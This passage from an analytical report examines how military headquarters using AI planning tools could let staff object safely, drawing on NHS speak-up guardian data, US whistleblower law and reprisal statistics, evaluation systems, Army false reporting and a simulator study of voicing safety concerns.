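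Only 1,104 people, or 2.9 per cent, reported being worse off in the latest year. It would be a mistake to use this rate as q, the chance of a penalty, for everyone who speaks up, because guardians can count only the detriment they hear about, and a poor appraisal may come a year after the case. Only 10,387 people gave feedback in 2025/26. If guardians had learned of detriment only from them, the rate in that group would have been about 11 per cent. Some of the 1,104 may also have come to the guardian because they had already suffered for raising the matter elsewhere.

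Most cases brought to guardians are unlike an objection to a plan. In 2025/26 about 41 per cent involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, and a similar share involved workers' own safety or wellbeing. Patient safety or quality, the category closest to a warning about an unsafe bridge, fell from 32.0 per cent of cases in 2017/18 to 17.5 per cent, although the number of such cases almost tripled. Staff do bring such warnings to guardians, but the figures are better evidence about complaints of mistreatment than about disagreement over a decision.

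### Feeling safe and expecting action

The NHS surveys its staff every year, and the 2025 results separate fear from futility better than the American military climate survey does.

| Kind of concern | Felt safe raising it | Confident the organisation would act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

At least 15% of staff felt safe reporting unsafe practice but were not confident that anything would be done about it. A guardian who only protects them from reprisal would not solve that problem.

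All four measures fell from their 2024 levels, and the combined score was the lowest in five years. The National Guardian's Office described a widening "action gap" between feeling safe and expecting action. An earlier index rose from 75.5 per cent in 2015 to 78.7 per cent in 2019, but it combined different questions, including whether staff would be treated fairly after an incident. The two series therefore cannot be used to tell whether guardians improved confidence before it fell. Most staff who answer the survey have probably never contacted a guardian, so their answers mainly reflect how their managers behave.

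### How much time and independence guardians have

Jones and colleagues carried out the main independent evaluation. They interviewed 87 guardians by telephone, then spent three months in each of six trusts, where they held more than 100 interviews and observed about 240 hours of meetings and other work. They found so much variation that they could not meaningfully compare one trust's guardian with another's.

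Of the 87 guardians, 44 had one day a week or less for the role, and some had no allocated time. Only 11 worked full time as guardians, while 59 combined the role with another job, such as nursing or human resources. Managers at one trust had told their guardian to expect one or two concerns a year, but the actual number was very different.

| Time for the role | Guardians | Said they could fully or mostly do it |
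|---|---|---|
| One day a week or less | 44 | 24 (55%) |
| Two or three days | 28 | 16 (57%) |
| Four or five days | 15 | 12 (80%) |

The guardians were assessing their own work, so some may have been reluctant to admit they were falling behind. Many worked unpaid hours or left colleagues to cover their other jobs. Others dealt with concerns as they came in but had no time to look for patterns or visit wards. Some limited their workload by making themselves less visible. A headquarters that gives the job to a busy officer may therefore receive few objections because few people know whom to call.

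How guardians are appointed also affects their independence. Trusts chose 33 of the 87 guardians informally, often after a senior manager approached them. One new director of nursing learned on her second day at work that she was the guardian. When trusts consulted their staff, the staff always wanted a full-time guardian recruited through open competition, and each time an outsider got the job.

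A senior guardian found that managers answered quickly, but some staff thought the guardian too senior to approach. Junior guardians sometimes had the opposite problem. A headquarters could have an officer of similar rank to the staff hear objections and a more senior officer get them answered. The Royal Wolverhampton trust does something similar with 16 volunteer "champions" from different professions, who help colleagues reach the guardian. The trust credits them with getting more doctors to speak up but gives no figures.

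In the case studies, the curiosity of a trust's leaders strongly influenced how well the guardian role worked. Some leaders searched the guardian's cases for signs of trouble and compared them with other information, while others looked mainly for reassurance. The evidence comes from interviews and observation at six sites, so it cannot show how much curiosity matters compared with money or time. It suggests that a guardian adds little when senior people don't want to know what staff are reporting.

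The interviews began in 2018, and conditions may have changed. The National Guardian's Office noted in *Speaking Up annual data report published* (2025) that trusts were appointing more full-time guardians. But James and West describe a small master's study, done almost nine years after the role began, that still found wide differences in protected time and support. In 2025/26, 37 per cent of the 184 support calls the Office handled came from guardians who needed help in their role, often because leaders gave them too little support or time.

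### The closure of the national office

In July 2025, Penny Dash's review of patient safety recommended that healthcare organisations take over the National Guardian's Office's responsibilities. The government's 10 Year Health Plan accepted this and added that "the distinct role of the guardian will no longer be required", as quoted by the whistleblowing charity Protect. The wording left the future of local guardians unclear. In August, the National Guardian's Office announced in *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain* (2025) that they would stay in the NHS Standard Contract, which sets the terms for NHS-funded care, for 2026/27.

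After a consultation in early 2026, the health service's national body published its decisions on 16 April in NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026). The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June. Local guardians remain, and their organisations now have more responsibility for them:

- Organisations must publish their guardians' names and contact details, because the national register has closed.
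- Organisations, instead of guardians, submit the figures to NHS England. For 2026/27 only trusts and the boards that plan local services have to do so.
- NHS England provides the basic training and confidential advice for guardians. The national office's reviews of particular groups or organisations have ended.
- The Care Quality Commission, which inspects healthcare providers, checks guardian arrangements in trusts as part of its inspections of leadership.

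The new arrangements therefore give guardians less support from outside the organisations that manage the service. Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises a Health Service Journal article in which experts warned that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. In the consultation, some people worried that guardians would hesitate to seek advice from a body that is also a regulator, and NHS England promised to keep its advisory and regulatory functions suitably separate. The old office's independence was also questionable, since NHS England and the Care Quality Commission funded it. It is too early to see the effect in the figures, and later totals will not be directly comparable because fewer kinds of organisation report.

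### When a channel collects complaints and nobody acts

In *When Organizational Voice Systems Fail* (2001), Karen Harlos found that formal channels that take in employees' complaints without resolving them can leave people more frustrated and with a stronger sense of injustice. A likely reason is that inviting complaints raises expectations. Officers can keep believing that the commander would change the plan if someone explained the problem, until they object and get no response.

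*When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (de Vries, Jehn and Terwel, 2012) uses the term "pseudo voice" for cases where managers invite employees to speak but don't intend to consider what they say. According to the summary in *strategy+business*, employees who notice this are likely to stop offering input and to clash with their colleagues. A sham procedure in a planning cell could therefore damage relations between officers who had worked well together.

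Going by Harlos's finding, people who had used a guardian would become less willing to do so again if English trusts often failed to act on what guardians told them. The share who said they would speak up again did fall, from 85.3 to 75.9 per cent over six years. Staff confidence that organisations would act also fell, and the use of anonymity rose.

The share who said they would not speak up again barely changed, from 2.6 to 2.8 per cent. Most of the fall in yes answers was matched by a rise in "I don't know" answers, from 6.5 to 14.3 per cent. The national office introduced a new records system in April 2025, which may have affected how guardians recorded these answers. In the last quarter of 2025/26 the share answering yes was back at 80 per cent. If the channel had made most of its users angry, many more of them would probably have said they would not speak up again.

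Only 27.5 per cent of cases in 2025/26 produced any feedback, and frustrated people may be the least likely to reply. If half of those who gave no feedback would speak up again, the true share of people willing to do so would be about 57 per cent. The published figures also do not separate people whose concern led to action from those whose concern did not, and that comparison is needed to test Harlos's finding properly. The guardian data are consistent with growing doubt about whether speaking up helps, but do not show that guardians caused that doubt.

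A headquarters should record what happened to each objection as well as the objection itself. If the appointed recipient passes on ten objections and the commander answers two, adding another route for objections will not help.

### What carries over to a headquarters

Guardians usually have days or weeks to handle a concern, while a brigade staff may have to complete an order in less than a day. A part-time recipient who works one day a week would miss most planning cycles. A full-time recipient on twelve-hour shifts would still miss half of a round-the-clock operation, so the headquarters needs at least two. It also needs a deadline for answering objections, perhaps half an hour, because a reply won't help the major once the battalions have started moving.

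The major's objection is easier to settle than most of the guardians' cases. Deciding whether a manager bullied a nurse may take weeks of interviews, whereas an engineer can often confirm a bridge rating in one call. The recipient can make that call without naming the major. The commander may still guess who objected, but this will matter less because the engineer will already have confirmed the objection.

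The recipient's own position is harder to solve. If the recipient serves under the same commander, they have the guardian's conflict of interest in a stronger form, since one person makes the decision, receives the objection and writes the recipient's evaluation. There are three obvious candidates:

- The executive officer sees the whole plan and can reach the commander at any time. But this officer works for the commander, has usually helped to shape the plan, and may share the commander's preference for it.
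- An officer at the division above is outside the commander's control and may have access to better engineers. The major might feel that calling them means going over the commander's head. The division also wants the order on time, so it is not entirely neutral.
- An officer lent by another brigade has no stake in the plan, and their own commander writes their evaluation. But they may not know the operation or have access to its systems, and a brigade in combat may have nobody to lend.

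For an exercise, the best choice is probably an officer borrowed from another brigade, because two brigades can each lend one to the other. In operations, an officer at division headquarters is more realistic, provided the commander tells the staff beforehand that they may call that officer directly. Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct and reprisal, are also outside the commander's staff, but their investigations are not designed to resolve an objection to a plan within an hour.

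Recipients should also introduce themselves to officers who join for a single operation. In the National Guardian's Office's last review, about 60 per cent of temporary workers felt they had no voice in the NHS, and some feared losing future shifts if they spoke up. An attached engineer who has been in the cell for two days may know more about a bridge than anyone else there but not know whom to tell about a concern.

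### The responsible AI officer

The nearest military proposal comes from *AI for Military Decision-Making*, an April 2025 paper by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner, Matthew Burtell and Tim Rudner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It recommends that military units designate a responsible AI officer, and its summary compares this officer to the services' existing safety and mishap programmes. The officer would bring new information about AI to the unit, improve its members' understanding of AI, report incidents to a higher authority, document system flaws and user mistakes, and reduce the risks of AI decision support.

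| | Guardian | Responsible AI officer |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Anything that gets in the way of good care | The unit's AI systems |
| Starting point | A worker raises a concern | A system fails or someone misuses it |
| Route outside the local leadership | Access to the board and, if needed, outside bodies | Incident reports to a higher authority |
| Listed power to stop a decision | None | None |

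For dissent, the most useful part of the proposal is reporting to a higher authority, because it gives the unit a regular reason to talk to someone above the commander about AI errors. If the major found that the planning system had used an outdated bridge rating, the responsible AI officer could report the flaw and warn other units using the same data. But mishap reports generally come after something has gone wrong. The summary does not list receiving objections from staff among the officer's duties, and if the officer only documented the error, the column would still be heading for the bridge.

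The job also covers only part of what the major might object to. If a human planner had used the old rating, the mistake would not be an AI incident. If the system's inputs are correct but the commander has misjudged the enemy, a specialist in AI has no special standing to say so. A headquarters could give both jobs to one person, which would save a post and let that person check the system's inputs. But an officer responsible for getting the staff to use AI well may become its advocate and be slow to believe that it is wrong.

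### Powers to annotate or hold a plan

Under either role as described, the major's objection would have little effect before the commander approves the plan. In the earlier cost table, a lower risk of punishment alone was not enough to make the major speak. A recipient therefore needs some power over what happens next. No study cited here tested a recipient with such power, so the powers below are proposals to test in exercises.

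| Power | How it would work for the bridge |
|---|---|
| See the plan and its dated inputs before approval | The recipient can confirm that the rating is old |
| Ask any section or the division to check a fact | An engineer supplies the current rating without knowing who raised it |
| Attach a note to the plan | The commander must answer the note in writing before approving the plan |
| Hold the affected part of the order for up to an hour | The staff do not send out the column's route until the engineer replies |

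The recipient should normally use the power to annotate a plan, because it takes almost no time. The recipient should sign the note and describe in it what will go wrong, and the note should stay with the plan when it goes to the division. The recipient would withdraw it only when someone had resolved the problem. A commander could still accept the risk, but would have to give a reason, and the major would learn what it was. This also protects against the frustration Harlos described, since an officer who gets a reasoned refusal knows the commander considered the point.

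A hold is a bigger step because it takes time from other people. If a brigade has 24 hours before it moves, the one-third/two-thirds rule gives its headquarters 8 hours and its battalions 16. A one-hour hold on the whole order would take a sixteenth of the battalions' time. If 30 per cent of objections are right, as in the earlier invented example, ten one-hour holds would stop about three unworkable plans. If 81 per cent are right, the rate reached by objectors who were rarely mistaken, ten holds would stop about eight.

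The person who receives objections should put a hold on a plan only for a checkable fact that would make part of it fail, and the hold should cover only the part that depends on that fact. If the objection is about a bridge, for example, battalions that will not use the bridge can start preparing. The commander should be able to end the hold at any time by recording a reason, so the decision stays with the commander. Armies already accept a similar interruption on firing ranges, where anyone who sees a danger can call a ceasefire.

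The commander can make holds less contentious by agreeing the grounds for them in advance. CSET's summary recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context a unit may use AI decision support. A commander could add that staff must not rely on a system's ranking of crossings if any bridge rating is more than, say, six months old. The recipient would then be applying the commander's own rule instead of challenging the commander's judgement of plan B.

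None of these powers will last if the commander can punish the recipient for using them. The recipient takes on some of the major's risk by signing the note, and will sooner or later delay an order that turns out to be sound. An officer outside the commander's control should write the recipient's evaluation, and the division should have to approve removing the recipient during an operation.

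## Protecting the dissenter's career

An outsider can evaluate the person who receives objections, but the evaluation of the logistics major who objects usually still depends on the commander. A commander who resents the objection can punish the major without a reprimand. Ranking the major one place lower among the unit's officers may be enough, and American law on reprisal offers little protection against that.

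### How a rating can drop without a reason

Under the system that the US Army introduced in 2014, an officer usually receives a report every year or on a change of superior. It affects a career in four steps:

1. The rater, normally the immediate superior, describes the officer's performance and ticks one of four boxes. Raters may put fewer than half of the officers of a given rank in the top box.
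2. The senior rater, usually the rater's own superior, judges the officer's potential for higher rank, again with four boxes. Fewer than half may be "Most Qualified". The senior rater adds a few lines, which often rank the officer against others of the same rank.
3. The report goes into the officer's permanent file.
4. A promotion board of senior officers, most of whom have never worked with the officer, reads the file among hundreds of others and recommends those it considers best qualified. It deliberates in secret and gives no reasons.

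In a brigade, the executive officer would typically rate the major, and the commander would be the senior rater. Suppose the commander senior-rates five majors. At most two can be rated "Most Qualified", though the real number varies a little because the Army applies the limit to a senior rater's running total. If the commander considered the major second of the five before the briefing and third afterwards, the major drops to "Highly Qualified". The commander does not have to explain the change, since at least three of the five must miss the top rating. The Army doesn't treat "Highly Qualified" as adverse, so the major has no right to put a reply in the file.

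The commander can do similar damage by writing "a strong officer" instead of "my second-best major", or by recommending someone else for the battalion job that majors normally need before promotion. The commander may not mean this as punishment, since an officer who challenges the commander can come across as a weaker performer, as in Burris's experiments.

One such report seldom ends a career, since the long-standing Pentagon guideline is to promote about 70 per cent of the majors considered for lieutenant colonel. It matters most to an officer near the cutoff for promotion. Officers passed over twice generally have to leave or retire, though a service can choose to keep them. The major can appeal against the report, but must produce clear and convincing evidence that it is wrong, which is difficult when the commander has only given an opinion about which officer is better.

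A hypothetical example shows why a single rating proves little. Suppose three in ten commanders always deny objectors the top rating, and the other seven give it to 40 per cent of their majors, whether or not those majors object. The table shows how the probability that a commander is in the punitive group rises with the number of objectors under that commander who miss the top rating.

| Objectors, none of them rated Most Qualified | Chance that the commander punishes objectors |
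|---|---|
| None yet | 30% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 77% |

A rating below the top box is weak evidence of retaliation against the first objector, because 60 per cent of majors miss the top box under a fair commander too. Low ratings for several objectors would be much stronger evidence, but the first objector can't show that pattern. The calculation assumes that objectors are as good at their jobs as everyone else.

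### Which objections the law protects

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act, section 1034 of title 10 of the US Code, forbids reprisal against a service member for a protected communication. Any lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general qualifies, whatever its subject. A communication to anyone in the chain of command qualifies only if the member reasonably believes that it shows one of the following:

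- a violation of law or regulation
- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety
- a threat by a service member or federal employee to kill or seriously injure people or to damage property.

The protection still applies if the member speaks aloud, to a superior who took part in the wrongdoing, or in the normal course of duty. An objection at a briefing can therefore be protected, but the statute usually doesn't cover its subject. The table applies the statute to things the major might tell the commander. These are interpretations, and no court or inspector general has ruled on the examples.

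| Objection to the commander | Protected? |
|---|---|
| Plan A would be faster than the plan the AI system recommends | No, this is a professional judgement |
| The system used an old bridge rating, so the column may get stuck | Probably not, unless a regulation requires a current rating |
| The bridge could collapse under loaded trucks and kill people | Arguable |
| The system recommends a strike on a hospital that the law of war protects | Yes, if the belief is reasonable |
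| The staff skipped a human review that a regulation requires | Yes, if the belief is reasonable |

The third row is arguable because it is unclear whether soldiers on a bridge count as the public. The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2025) reported a case in which an Army major alleged reprisal by an Air Force colonel after raising a danger to public health and safety. Investigators did not substantiate the reprisal, and they didn't explain in their published summary whether the warning itself qualified. A commander who sends a column over a bridge known to be unsafe might also be guilty of gross mismanagement, but an ordinary bad plan won't meet that standard.

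The statute applies in the same way whether a person or a machine recommended the plan. Binding rules about AI still matter because an officer can report violations of them, but few yet cover planning tools.

The major would therefore have the most protection for writing to Congress or an inspector general, which is the slowest route and probably the one the commander would resent most. The major would have the least protection for telling the commander in time to reroute the column.

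A service could close part of this gap with a regulation that requires commanders to answer recorded objections and forbids them to penalise the objector. An officer who reported a breach would then be reporting a violation of regulation, which the act covers. A brigade's own standing order is less certain to count, so the service's headquarters should issue the rule and a lawyer should check the wording.

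Article 132 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §932* reproduces, also makes it a crime to take an adverse personnel action with the intent to retaliate for a protected communication. It too does not cover ordinary objections, and a prosecutor must prove intent.

Germany gives more protection to soldiers whose complaints turn out to be wrong. Its Military Complaints Code forbids putting them at a disadvantage for making an unfounded complaint. Soldiers may also write directly to a parliamentary commissioner outside the defence ministry, and their superiors may not penalise them for it. But the Code covers complaints about how superiors or comrades treat a soldier, not disagreements about a river crossing, so the major would have much the same problem in Germany.

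### What an investigator has to find

An officer who suspects reprisal can complain to an inspector general. The services' inspectors general investigate many military cases under the oversight of the Pentagon's inspector general, who also investigates some directly. They need not investigate a complaint made more than a year after the officer learned of the personnel action. If that action is a performance rating, a promotion board may not see it until after the year has passed, so the officer might have to complain before knowing whether the rating had hurt their chances of promotion.

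The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* sets out four questions, of which investigators must answer the first three yes and the last no before they can substantiate reprisal:

1. Did the member make a protected communication, or did someone believe so?
2. Did someone take or threaten an unfavourable personnel action, or withhold a favourable one?
3. Did the person responsible know or suspect that the member had made the communication?
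4. Would the same action have happened without it?

Military reprisal investigations use a preponderance of the evidence standard, or more likely than not. A major who objects to an AI-recommended plan usually fails to meet it because the objection is not a protected communication. Even if it is protected, the commander can explain that the major would have ranked third of five anyway. Civilian federal employees have an easier task under a separate law. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the action, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

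An investigator told DVIDS, a Pentagon news service, in about 2014 that investigators compare the date of the complaint with the date of the personnel action and ask whether the superior knew of the complaint. She was describing complaints to an inspector general or Congress, but the same evidence would matter for an objection at a briefing. A dated record of the objection would therefore help an officer who later alleges reprisal.

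The substantiated case closest to a dispute about operations came from a Navy cyber unit at Fort Meade. According to The Daily Muck's *Reports of Reprisal by Navy Official Substantiated*, an officer had reported that the commander misrepresented the unit's "mission-ready status". The commander then recommended revoking the officer's security clearance, and DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) announced a finding of reprisal. The officer alleged a false statement, which fits the statute more easily than a disagreement about a plan does. The clearance recommendation was also a distinct act that investigators could examine, and it was much more visible than a drop from second to third place in a ranking.

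The remedy often comes late. Ira Rushing, a military lawyer, told reporters that the boards that correct military records were taking close to two years to get through their backlogs (Military Times, *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system*, 2026). Promotion boards normally meet every year, so two could consider the major in that time. A special board can reconsider an officer after a correction, but by then others have filled the jobs the major would have had. In one civilian's case at Army Cyber Command, DoD OIG published its findings in January 2024 and the Army reported its remedy in February 2025. Several years after the harm, the command removed a 2019 performance appraisal and paid full back pay and more than $238,000 in damages.

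Consequences for those who commit reprisal vary. The Secretary of the Navy took no action in the Fort Meade case because the person responsible had retired and the complainant had already been made whole. In other cases in the 2025 report, commands issued reprimands.

### What the complaint figures can show

Inspectors general receive many complaints and substantiate few, but the published figures cover different groups and stages.

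| Period | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2011 | Military reprisal complaints | 436 |
| Fiscal year 2021 | Reprisal and restriction complaints received | 1,680 |
| Fiscal year 2021 | Reprisal and restriction complaints closed | 1,676 |
| April–September 2025 | Reprisal investigations closed by the Pentagon's office | 9, of which 1 substantiated |
| April–September 2025 | Restriction investigations closed by the Pentagon's office | 4, of which 2 substantiated |

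The 2011 figure comes from POGO's *Pentagon Watchdogs Rarely Side with Military Whistleblowers*, the 2021 figures from Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*, and the 2025 figures from DoD OIG (2026). Restriction means stopping a service member from communicating with Congress or an inspector general. The office's next half-year summary, DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), lists 15 concluded investigations to March 2026, but this total also includes investigations of misconduct by senior officials. The office has substantiated at least one reprisal case since September 2025, at the Army War College, which DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2025) announced in December.

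Dividing the one substantiated case by the 1,680 complaints would not give a valid substantiation rate, because the figures come from different years and the nine investigations exclude those that the services conducted. The one case involved a contractor, Honeywell, so the Pentagon's office did not substantiate any reprisal against a service member in those six months. Even the rate of one in nine is very uncertain, because with so few investigations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to nearly half.

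A low substantiation rate is also compatible with very different amounts of reprisal. Suppose 100 officers complain and investigators substantiate 10 cases. Perhaps 40 officers suffered reprisal and investigators could prove only a quarter of the cases, or perhaps only 10 did and investigators could prove them all. A finding of "not substantiated" covers both false accusations and true ones for which the evidence fell just short of "more likely than not." POGO, a watchdog group, argued that better fact-finding might raise the rate.

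The complaint figures also leave out anyone too frightened to complain. In about 2014, inspectors general still could not investigate anonymous reprisal complaints, according to DVIDS's *‘Whistleblower Law’ Gains Momentum*. An officer who knows that the act doesn't cover a dispute over plan B also has little reason to complain. The figures are therefore almost useless for estimating how likely an officer is to be penalized for objecting to a plan. They are more useful for judging how often complainants obtain a remedy, which few do.

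One encouraging sign from the two restriction cases is that investigators can take intimidation seriously without a written threat, at least where the law clearly covers the conversation. They concluded from an Air Force colonel's words, rank and dismissive manner that a reasonable service member would have stopped communicating with Congress.

### Removals and blocked promotions in 2025 and 2026

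On 30 September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told hundreds of senior officers that the inspector general system had been "weaponized" in favour of complainers and poor performers. He also signed a memo ordering the inspector general to identify complainants, dismiss complaints that were not credible and meet tighter deadlines, according to The Independent's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog, advocates say it will*. Hegseth offered no evidence for his claim in the speech, and the inspector general was investigating him at the time over his use of the Signal messaging app.

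The services have since changed their complaint rules. An Army directive of March 2026 gives inspectors general seven duty days to judge whether a misconduct complaint is credible (STL.News' *Army IG Overhaul Restores Command Authority* (2026)). They can close complaints about events more than a year old unless compelling new evidence appears, and they cannot direct what a commander does with a case they refer. The directive leaves the statutory protection against reprisal in place. The Navy and Marine Corps limits on anonymous complaints still allow commanders to act on an anonymous report (Military Times' *Navy restricts process for anonymously reporting harassment and discrimination* (2026)).

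These changes affect reports of misconduct more than objections to plans. Losing anonymity also changes little for reprisal complaints, which already required a name. But an officer deciding whether to object may take the speech as a sign of how the institution sees people who complain. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, told The Independent that she feared a major chilling effect on reports of harassment, bullying and racism. Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, reported similar warnings about whistleblowing from lawmakers of both parties.

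By July 2026 Hegseth had also fired or sidelined nearly three dozen generals and admirals and blocked the promotion of 40 colonels and Navy captains whom boards had selected, according to The Daily Beast. In April he dismissed the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, and two other generals. The reasons for the dismissals are disputed. Truthout's *Hegseth Says He's Ending Ban on Troops Carrying Personal Firearms on Bases* relays a New York Times account in which unnamed officials cited long-running grievances, including George's refusal to take four officers off a promotion list.

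Two former officers told MS NOW that they had been forced into early retirement after questioning command decisions. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their pensions. Joel Valdez, the acting Pentagon press secretary, called the charge "completely false" and challenged the accusers to put their names to it. He denied that any general or admiral had been fired for raising concerns but did not address colonels whose promotions Hegseth blocked. The Daily Beast does not give the two officers' ranks, so both accounts could be true.

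MS NOW later reported that officials had used internet searches to find grounds for blocking promotions, according to *Varpa sprengju um varnarmálaráðherra sem lofaði að láta verðleika ráða stöðuhækkunum* (2026), published by the Icelandic outlet DV. A senior official described targets who had supported diversity programmes, helped enforce the COVID-19 vaccine requirement, taken part in the withdrawal from Afghanistan or had links to General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two officers confirmed the account. They had learned by telephone that their promotions were off and had no chance to respond. The report also alleges that Hegseth exceeded his powers, because only the president may remove an officer from a list for promotion to general and the rules on delaying a promotion require written reasons and a chance to reply.

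Most of these alleged grounds are past duties or associations, and none is telling a superior that a plan would fail, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to the major. They could still make the major's commander, a colonel who may hope to become a general, less willing to contradict the division or to hear objections that would require doing so. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that military leaders must be able to give candid advice without fear of retaliation.

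No published survey appears to show whether staff officers have become less candid since September 2025. The Army and Air Force surveys described earlier are too old, and the critics' warnings are predictions. The Pentagon may already have useful data from its climate survey, which asked the same question about reprisal in 2024 and 2025. A rise in expected reprisal would support the critics, though the survey would not show which event caused it. Fewer complaints would show very little, since the new rules make some complaints harder to file and easier to close.

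### Protections a headquarters could try

Nobody appears to have tested any of the following protections on officers who objected to a plan.

| Protection | Status | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A senior rater other than the commander whom the officer contradicted | Untested | None for objections to plans |
| A recorded objection that a promotion board can see | Untested | Investigators already use dates and evidence of what a superior knew |
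| A review of ratings after a dissent | Untested | Boards can correct records, but only case by case and after a complaint |
| Rating commanders on how they handle objections | Untested | An Army programme introduced in 2020 collected peers' and subordinates' views of candidates for command |

Changing the senior rater would address the penalty most directly. After a recorded objection, the division's deputy commander could take over as the major's senior rater for that year. But the deputy would see little of the major's daily work and would probably ask the commander for an opinion, which could bring the penalty back. An officer expecting a poor report might also file a trivial objection to escape it. A headquarters could limit both problems by keeping the commander's report and having the deputy add a second one only if the person who receives objections confirms that the major raised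 a checkable fact.

Showing the objection to a promotion board could harm the officer. If only 30 per cent of objections were right, as in the earlier invented example, seven entries in ten would show the board that the officer had been mistaken. Even a correct objection might make a board member wonder whether the officer is difficult to work with. The recipient should therefore keep the record outside the promotion file and release it only to an investigator, a reviewer of ratings or the officer. The officer could then choose to use it.

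A review of ratings is probably the best protection to try first, because it doesn't require the major to accuse anyone and can cover objections that the whistleblower act doesn't. Once a year, someone at division would compare objectors' ratings with those of other officers under the same commander and with the objectors' own earlier ratings. The comparison with earlier ratings helps distinguish reprisal from the other reasons, described earlier, why people who raise warnings may get lower ratings.

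One commander may have too few objectors for a clear result, but a division can pool the figures from all its headquarters. If 40 officers objected and 40 per cent of comparable officers received the top rating, about 16 of the objectors should have received it. If only 8 did, a number that low would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The division would still not know which commanders were responsible, but it would know that staff had good reason to be afraid of objecting.

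Rating commanders on how they handle objections would give them a career reason to listen. Since commanders can manipulate a count of objections, the division could instead check whether they answered each objection with a reason before the deadline, and whether objectors' ratings fell afterwards. This depends on the division commander wanting to hear bad news. One who doesn't could reward the brigade that reports the fewest problems, whatever the rating form requires.

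These protections would cover evaluations written within the division, which are the most likely to hurt a major. They would not stop a former commander from giving a poor opinion by telephone when another unit asks about the major, or restore a promotion that the Secretary of Defense had blocked.

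## Testing whether staff use the procedure

Once a headquarters has a dissent procedure and some protection for the people who use it, the commander will want to know whether it works. The completed forms alone may not show this. Officers would write "no objection" if the plans were sound, but also if they had missed an error or had noticed one and decided to keep quiet.

Suppose a headquarters approves 100 plans, 20 of which contain a serious error. The staff notice 16 of these errors and make no mistaken objections. The table shows what the file would contain, depending on how many of the 16 they raise.

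| Noticed errors that staff raise | Objections | "No objection" entries | Entries hiding a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| A quarter | 4 | 96 | 16 (17%) |
| All | 16 | 84 | 4 (5%) |

Most entries read "no objection" even when the staff are completely candid. If they raise only a quarter of what they notice, a "no objection" entry lowers the chance of a serious error only from 20 per cent to 17 per cent, so the commander learns very little from it. The commander can't tell which row applies, because nobody knows how many of the plans were bad.

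### Signing for work that nobody did

Some officers may sign without having looked at the plan. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how US Army officers certify that they have met requirements when they have not. An earlier Army War College study had counted 297 days of required training for company commanders, who had 256 days available. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete everything required of them before deployment. Units could rarely admit this, so some of their reports had to be false.

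Wong and Gerras then spoke with "scores of officers", from captains at two Army posts to staff in the Pentagon and former brigade commanders. Many first insisted that they had never given a false report. After about 20 minutes they would start to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then gave examples more freely. One captain recalled that squads of nine picked their smartest member to take an online course nine times, once for each soldier. Another reported for months that 90 per cent of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing they would break down if moved. Pentagon staff officers who received such data said they knew it was wrong.

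Several of these findings apply to a form for objections. Wong and Gerras argue that lying is easier at a distance, so an officer who would not falsely tell a superior in person that a unit was trained might still tick a box to certify it. A "no objection" box would be just as easy to tick. Some officers said they took more care over reports that a commander would read than over those that went only to staff, so a form that the commander visibly answers may get more honest entries. One officer said colleagues turn on the person who tells the truth, because that person has exposed themselves.

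The comparison is limited because the main cause Wong and Gerras identify is an impossible workload, and writing "no objection" takes seconds. It would become part of the workload, though, if a headquarters required a signature on every product of an AI system.

Wong and Gerras's study included no survey, so it cannot show how common false reporting is, and it does not explain how they chose the officers. The 20 minutes of denial may mean that officers need time to be frank, or that persistent questioning led them to describe ordinary rounding up as dishonesty. Army Times (2015) described the evidence as anonymous anecdotes. According to RallyPoint's *Army's paradox*, some readers agreed with the study and others felt it unfairly questioned the integrity of the officer corps. War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves* called it "devastating". A naval forum later republished it as *Lying to Ourselves,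 Part One*, with a note that the problem was not limited to one service.

These are reactions, and nobody appears to have followed up the study by counting false reports. The study's strongest evidence is the training arithmetic, which doesn't depend on what anyone admitted. Its findings also fit those of a 1970 War College study, which found inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army".

For minor matters, Wong and Gerras recommend sampling or auditing instead of relying on an officer's signature. Planting an error in an AI recommendation applies the same idea to dissent, because the assessor knows in advance that staff have something to object to.

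### A hospital test with seven planted errors

The closest completed test took place at a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. St.Pierre, Scholler and colleagues (2012), in *Äußern Assistenzärzte und Pflegekräfte sicherheitsrelevante Bedenken?* (Do residents and nurses voice safety concerns?), observed 41 residents and 18 nurses in an anaesthesia simulator. Each group worked with a senior doctor or specialist whom they knew from the hospital. After three ordinary cases, the researchers secretly asked this doctor to make seven mistakes in the fourth. These included leaving the oxygen supply turned off and ordering a muscle relaxant that could kill the patient, who had high potassium. The doctor was to ignore hints but, if anyone objected plainly, thank them, correct the mistake and move on to the next.

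Staff could fix four of the mistakes without a word, for instance by turning on the oxygen, and they usually did. For the other three, somebody had to speak. Staff noticed these in 66 per cent of cases and raised them in 28 per cent. Two researchers then rated the remarks on video:

- 35 per cent were only hints.
- 25 per cent mentioned the problem but did not press it.
- 40 per cent addressed it clearly.

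Fewer than one case in ten ended with a successful intervention.

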